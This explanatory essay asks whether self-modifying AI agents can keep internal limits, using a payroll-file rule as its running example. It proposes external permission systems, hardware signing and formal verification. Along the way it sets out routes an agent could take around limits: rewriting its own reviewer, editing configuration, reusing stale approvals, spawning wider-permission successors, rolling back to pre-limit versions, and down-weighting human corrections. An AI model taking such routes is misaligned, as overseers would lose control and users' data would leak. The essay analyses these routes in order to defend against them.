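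The central theorem is that some finite series of rewrites leads from such a program to any other source code, and that no working part is immune. The difficult part to replace is the code that does the rewriting, because a program that overwrites the instruction it is executing will probably crash. The proof avoids this in three steps:

1. Write the replacement into a spare part of the program, as plain data.
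2. Change the pointer that determines where execution starts, so that the next round runs the replacement.
3. Overwrite the old code, which is now inactive.

Suppose an office agent's program contains a rule against opening the payroll file and a reviewer that rejects any edit to that rule. The reviewer is part of the same program, so a series of edits can replace the reviewer and then delete the rule. A second reviewer guarding the first could be rewritten too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that a rule stored inside the program is only a policy the program currently follows. An unconditional guarantee needs a boundary that the program cannot change, in hardware, a separate system or an institution.

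### "Can be rewritten" and "will be rewritten"

The proof assumes that the program can obtain its exact source code, locate each part of it, and have the computer run any successor it writes. The simulator, evaluator and modifier must also always finish. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no evidence that current language models meet all the conditions, partly because a model cannot read all its own weights while it runs. This finding offers limited reassurance, because an agent does not need deep knowledge of itself to delete a line from its harness.

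A more serious gap is that the theorem covers what is possible, not what any given program will do. Under the paper's definitions, a program's stored modifier and evaluator fully determine its successor, so each program can lead to only one sequence of successors. To reach an arbitrary target, the proof replaces the modifier with one that counts through every possible string of text, and the evaluator with one that accepts everything. A program whose modifier always copied both itself and the payroll rule unchanged would keep the rule for ever.

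The theorem is therefore best read as showing that a program's ability to edit itself does not by itself protect a rule. To guarantee the rule from inside the program, someone would have to prove that the particular modifier, the part that makes the edits, always preserves it. In today's agents the modifier is a language model that reads logs, documents and sometimes messages from strangers, and nobody can prove that such a model will always preserve the rule.

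An evaluator cannot fill the gap completely either. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible edit whether it is an improvement. The same limit applies to deciding whether the edited program would ever send out payroll data. An evaluator can still be safe if it rejects every edit it cannot verify, but it will then reject many harmless ones.

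### The odds over 1,000 edits

Suppose each accepted edit has a probability *q* of weakening an internal check, independently of the others. The probability that the check survives *n* edits is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each edit has a 0.1% chance of breaking the limit (*q* = 0.1%), the limit's chance of surviving 1,000 edits is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving falls to about 50% after 693 edits. The 0.1% is an illustration, but 1,000 edits is realistic, since Hope, the Ouroboros agent, has already made more. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 edits, *q* would have to be about one in 100,000. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need to examine about 300,000 accepted edits and find no failures.

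Real edits are not independent, mainly because one edit can weaken the review of later ones. Suppose the risk to the payroll rule is only 0.01% per edit while the reviewer is working properly. By the simple formula, the rule has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 edits. If each edit also has a 0.1% chance of disabling the reviewer, after which the risk to the rule rises to 1% per edit, the chance of survival falls to 37%, even though the risk per edit started at a tenth of the risk in the first example.

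A single cause can also produce many bad edits. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes attacks in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules into its harness. On later, harmless tasks, those rules turned off security checks, such as the one that verifies a website's identity. Selecting for high scores can also remove a check. If the check makes the agent fail some tasks, a system that keeps high-scoring versions will favour versions without it.

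The formula is too pessimistic in treating a weakened check as lost for good, because people can notice the fault and restore an earlier version. But as Wei and colleagues point out, a rollback reverses only the effects that the recovery system covers. It can restore the payroll rule but cannot retrieve salary data that the agent has already e-mailed.

Rollback can even remove a limit. The survey warns that when safety rules tighten, old scores in an archive of earlier agents go out of date, so unsafe versions can stay in use until someone retests them. Ouroboros's constitution exempts recovery from review if it restores a version that reviewers approved before. Rolling back to an approved version that predates a data limit would therefore remove that limit without a new review.

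### When the system's own goals favour the limit

The best reply to this argument is that a system might have its own reasons to keep a limit. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions (the measures by which they rank outcomes) from modification.

An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. It has reason to guard against any edit that would make it want to burn them, because its future self would destroy what it now values. An agent whose goals included keeping salaries confidential would have a similar reason to check its own edits for leaks, which could make *q* much smaller than in the earlier example.

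Omohundro allows for cases in which an agent would change its own goals. An agent in a conflict might adopt a goal of retaliating even to its own detriment, then reveal that goal to deter an opponent. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to modify its goals in favour of a marketer's products.

The Gödel machine has a stricter safeguard. Before each rewrite, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, requires a proof that

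u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and continue searching)

where u is the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life. It may change u itself only if the new version is provably better according to the old one. If its assumptions about its hardware and surroundings are correct, it never makes an edit that harms its goals. The price is that it must forgo every improvement it cannot prove.

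Both arguments apply only to what the program's goals include, and those goals may not include a data limit. Suppose an office agent earns one point for each question it answers. The payroll check blocks 20 of every 1,000 questions. Without the check, the agent would answer all 1,000 but leak salaries once, and people detect one leak in ten. The table gives the expected score per 1,000 questions.

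| What the goal counts | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 980 | 1,000 |
| Questions answered, minus 50 points for each leak | 980 | 950 |
| Questions answered, minus 50 points for each leak that people detect | 980 | 995 |

Only the second goal gives the program a reason to keep the check. Under the other two, a Gödel machine would delete the check as soon as it proved that doing so would serve its goal, and the proof would be correct. A company could easily choose the third goal, because it looks like a sensible penalty and the company can only penalise the leaks it knows about.

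Omohundro recognised this problem too, arguing that if a change serves a system's goals, the system will treat any barrier to it as a problem to solve. If the system were forbidden to alter its own code, it might build other agents to run the altered version, or it might obey the ban literally by adding a layer on top of its program and making the changes there.

Even an agent with the second goal in the table has a reason to prevent leaks but not to keep this particular check, so it might replace the check with one it wrongly expects to work better. Today's agents are also far from having a single explicit goal that anyone could inspect this way.

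An agent can also keep its present limits while becoming harder to correct. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If corrections tend to lower its reward, it may get more reward by editing its learning rule to give them less weight. It would still pass the usual tests, because its current behaviour would hardly change. An office agent like this might keep refusing to open the payroll file but fail to adopt a new rule about medical records.

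Wang and colleagues support the idea with a small artificial experiment and offer no evidence from deployed agents. They propose testing after each edit whether a fixed amount of correction still changes the agent. For data limits, a simpler remedy is to put the new rule in a permission system that the agent does not have to learn from.

### Indirect ways to write to the boundary

Moving the payroll check outside the agent's program doesn't remove the need to protect it. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) argues that any guarantee about self-modification depends on a context that stays stable while someone judges the change. No practical boundary is completely fixed, because engineers have to be able to repair it. An agent without permission to write to the boundary may still influence something that has permission.

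The most direct way for a program to get around a limit is to change its configuration. The code that checks file access may be read-only while the list of permitted files is not, which is roughly how Amp was able to approve its own commands. The second step of the proof works the same way, because it changes only a pointer stored as data and leaves the old code intact until a different program is running. A boundary therefore includes every setting that affects what it allows.

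An AI agent can mistake a stored record of a past approval for permission to act again. Suppose an agent records that the finance director approved sending a payroll summary to an auditor in March. In June, another agent reads the unaltered note and treats it as standing approval. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that safety depends on whether stored information is still legitimate in its later use, so preserving its content accurately is not enough. A permission system can prevent this misuse by accepting only unexpired approvals that it issued itself.

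Successor systems offer a way round limits that apply to one agent. An agent that cannot open the payroll file might write a scheduled program that runs under an administrator's account, or start another agent with wider permissions. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends that a modified harness should never be able to grant itself more access than its parent had:

permissions(successor) ⊆ permissions(parent)

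Wei and colleagues also recommend that creating a new capability should not give an agent the authority to use it. An agent could then write a tool for reading payroll files, but the tool would fail until someone with separate authority granted it access. Checking each successor alone is not enough, though, and Wei and colleagues list validating combined behaviour as an open problem.

Changes made through human maintainers are the hardest to prevent, because maintainers are supposed to have write access. An agent can propose a change to the limit, explain it persuasively and wait for a tired engineer to approve it. The agent may do this without bad intent. After repeatedly failing to open a file, for example, it may mistake the permission rule for a bug and report it.

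AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so this route is in daily use. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used Claude Opus 5.5 to analyse the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. From a couple of short prompts, the model proposed 16 changes that fixed bugs. It was writing code for the kind of software that runs models like it. Whether a limit in such software is outside the model's reach depends on how carefully people review the changes.

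An operating system can block access to a file without human approval, so Zhang, Yuan and Zhang go too far when they call human and institutional oversight the only natural outer boundary at present. But they are right that the equipment for approving changes should be physically and administratively outside the program's reach.

### Separate authority and hardware

The simplest protection is to separate the power to propose a change from the power to install it. The agent's account can submit a new version of the permission rules, but only a different account, on a machine the agent cannot use, can install it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* applies the same principle to scoring programs and logs, so that an agent cannot hide the evidence of a bad edit.

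This works best when the separate authority has an exact test. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own methods for proving theorems. A fixed program that the agents cannot alter uses Lean, a proof-checking system, to check whether each theorem has been proved, and ignores the agents' reports. A data boundary usually has no equally exact test for whether an edit could cause a leak.

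Without such a test, the separate authority has to rely on judgement. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of harmful changes, the rate at which Claude Code's auto mode missed actions that went too far. Two independent reviewers would both miss only about 2.9%, but two copies of the same model may miss much the same 17%. A human and a model probably share fewer blind spots than two models do, but only if the human reads the change. The people in charge can also be wrong. Ganesan thinks the main remaining risk in the Infinity Machine is the parts that the operator wrote, not the agent.

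Hardware can make the separation harder to bypass. In a typical design, the manufacturer stores a public key in the chip, where software cannot change it. When the computer starts, permanent code in the chip runs the next program only if it has a valid signature, and that program checks the one after it. An agent that gained full control of the disk could overwrite the permission program, but the altered version would not start.

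Like attestation, a signature does not show that the program is correct. The chain also may not cover settings that change daily, and its protection depends on who controls the signing key. If a company's release system signs whatever passes its automatic tests, an agent that can edit those tests can indirectly change any software the chip accepts.

A key stored in one chip does not restrict a successor program running on another. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that spends ten years of its 100-year life building itself faster hardware. For present-day agents, the closest equivalent is renting a second server, which a company can prevent by limiting the agent's spending and outbound network traffic.

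### Proving the boundary correct

Bugs in the boundary itself can also let an attacker or an agent past it. For example, if a proxy mishandles a malformed request, the sender may be able to run code inside the proxy and switch off its checks. Formal verification can rule out some of these bugs by proving that a program satisfies a written specification for every permitted input.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously required years of expert work, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

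The team started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that 239 of these tests would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them.

People can trust the proofs without trusting Claude's reasoning, because a small program in the proof system Rocq checked them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts their length at a billion lines, too many for anyone to read. This method suits language models well because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model has to try again. It is a much better safeguard than a second model's opinion, because a persuasive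 explanation has no effect on the checker.

The stated scope is narrower than "123 secure libraries" might suggest:

- The proofs cover the chosen test programs, so a function that no test calls could still have a bug.
- They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory. A proxy or hypervisor normally handles many tasks at once.
- They assume that Linux behaves as the team's model of it describes. In Claude Code's sandbox, however, the operating system is the component that enforces the limit, so its correctness is exactly what an outsider would want proved.
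- In some cases, Claude first had to patch the library, so the proof does not apply to copies without the patch.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering the whole run of one Linux program on an x86 processor. x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V ones but much more widely used.

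More important for data limits, a program can leak everything without crashing. The original Cowork proxy let files go to an attacker's account on an approved domain, and it could have passed a proof of this kind. It could even have passed a proof that it forwarded requests only to approved domains, because that was what it did. To exclude the attack, the specification would have needed a second condition. For every request *r*,

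forwarded(*r*) ⇒ destination(*r*) is approved, and token(*r*) = the session's token

A model could probably prove this for a small proxy today, but someone has to think of the second condition before an attacker does. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, find that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the main difficulty. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, agents write the proofs, ordinary software checks them, and people concentrate on reviewing the specifications.

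Faults can also lie in code that the proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The test found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified code ran on. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examines a bug in a system whose makers had announced that its core components were verified. The proofs had established strong properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

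Engineers can also require a proof for later edits. The agent may rewrite the proxy, but a separate machine installs the new version only if it comes with a checked proof that it meets the specification. Like the Gödel machine, this design requires a proof before a change, but the agent doesn't choose what has to be proved. Engineers then have to keep the specification, the checker and the installer out of the agent's reach. Together these are much less code than a whole proxy, and closer to what Anderson's panel thought people could analyse completely. Some safe edits will be rejected because nobody can find a proof for them, which is acceptable for a component that should rarely change.

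Without the gate, a check that has an independent 0.1% risk of being broken by each edit has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 edits. With the gate, an edit can break the specified rule only if the checker, the installer or the hardware fails. The main remaining risk is that the specification was incomplete from the start. If those three components work and engineers are right to be 95% confident that the specification covers every way to leak the data, the check has at least a 95% chance of surviving, however many edits the agent makes.
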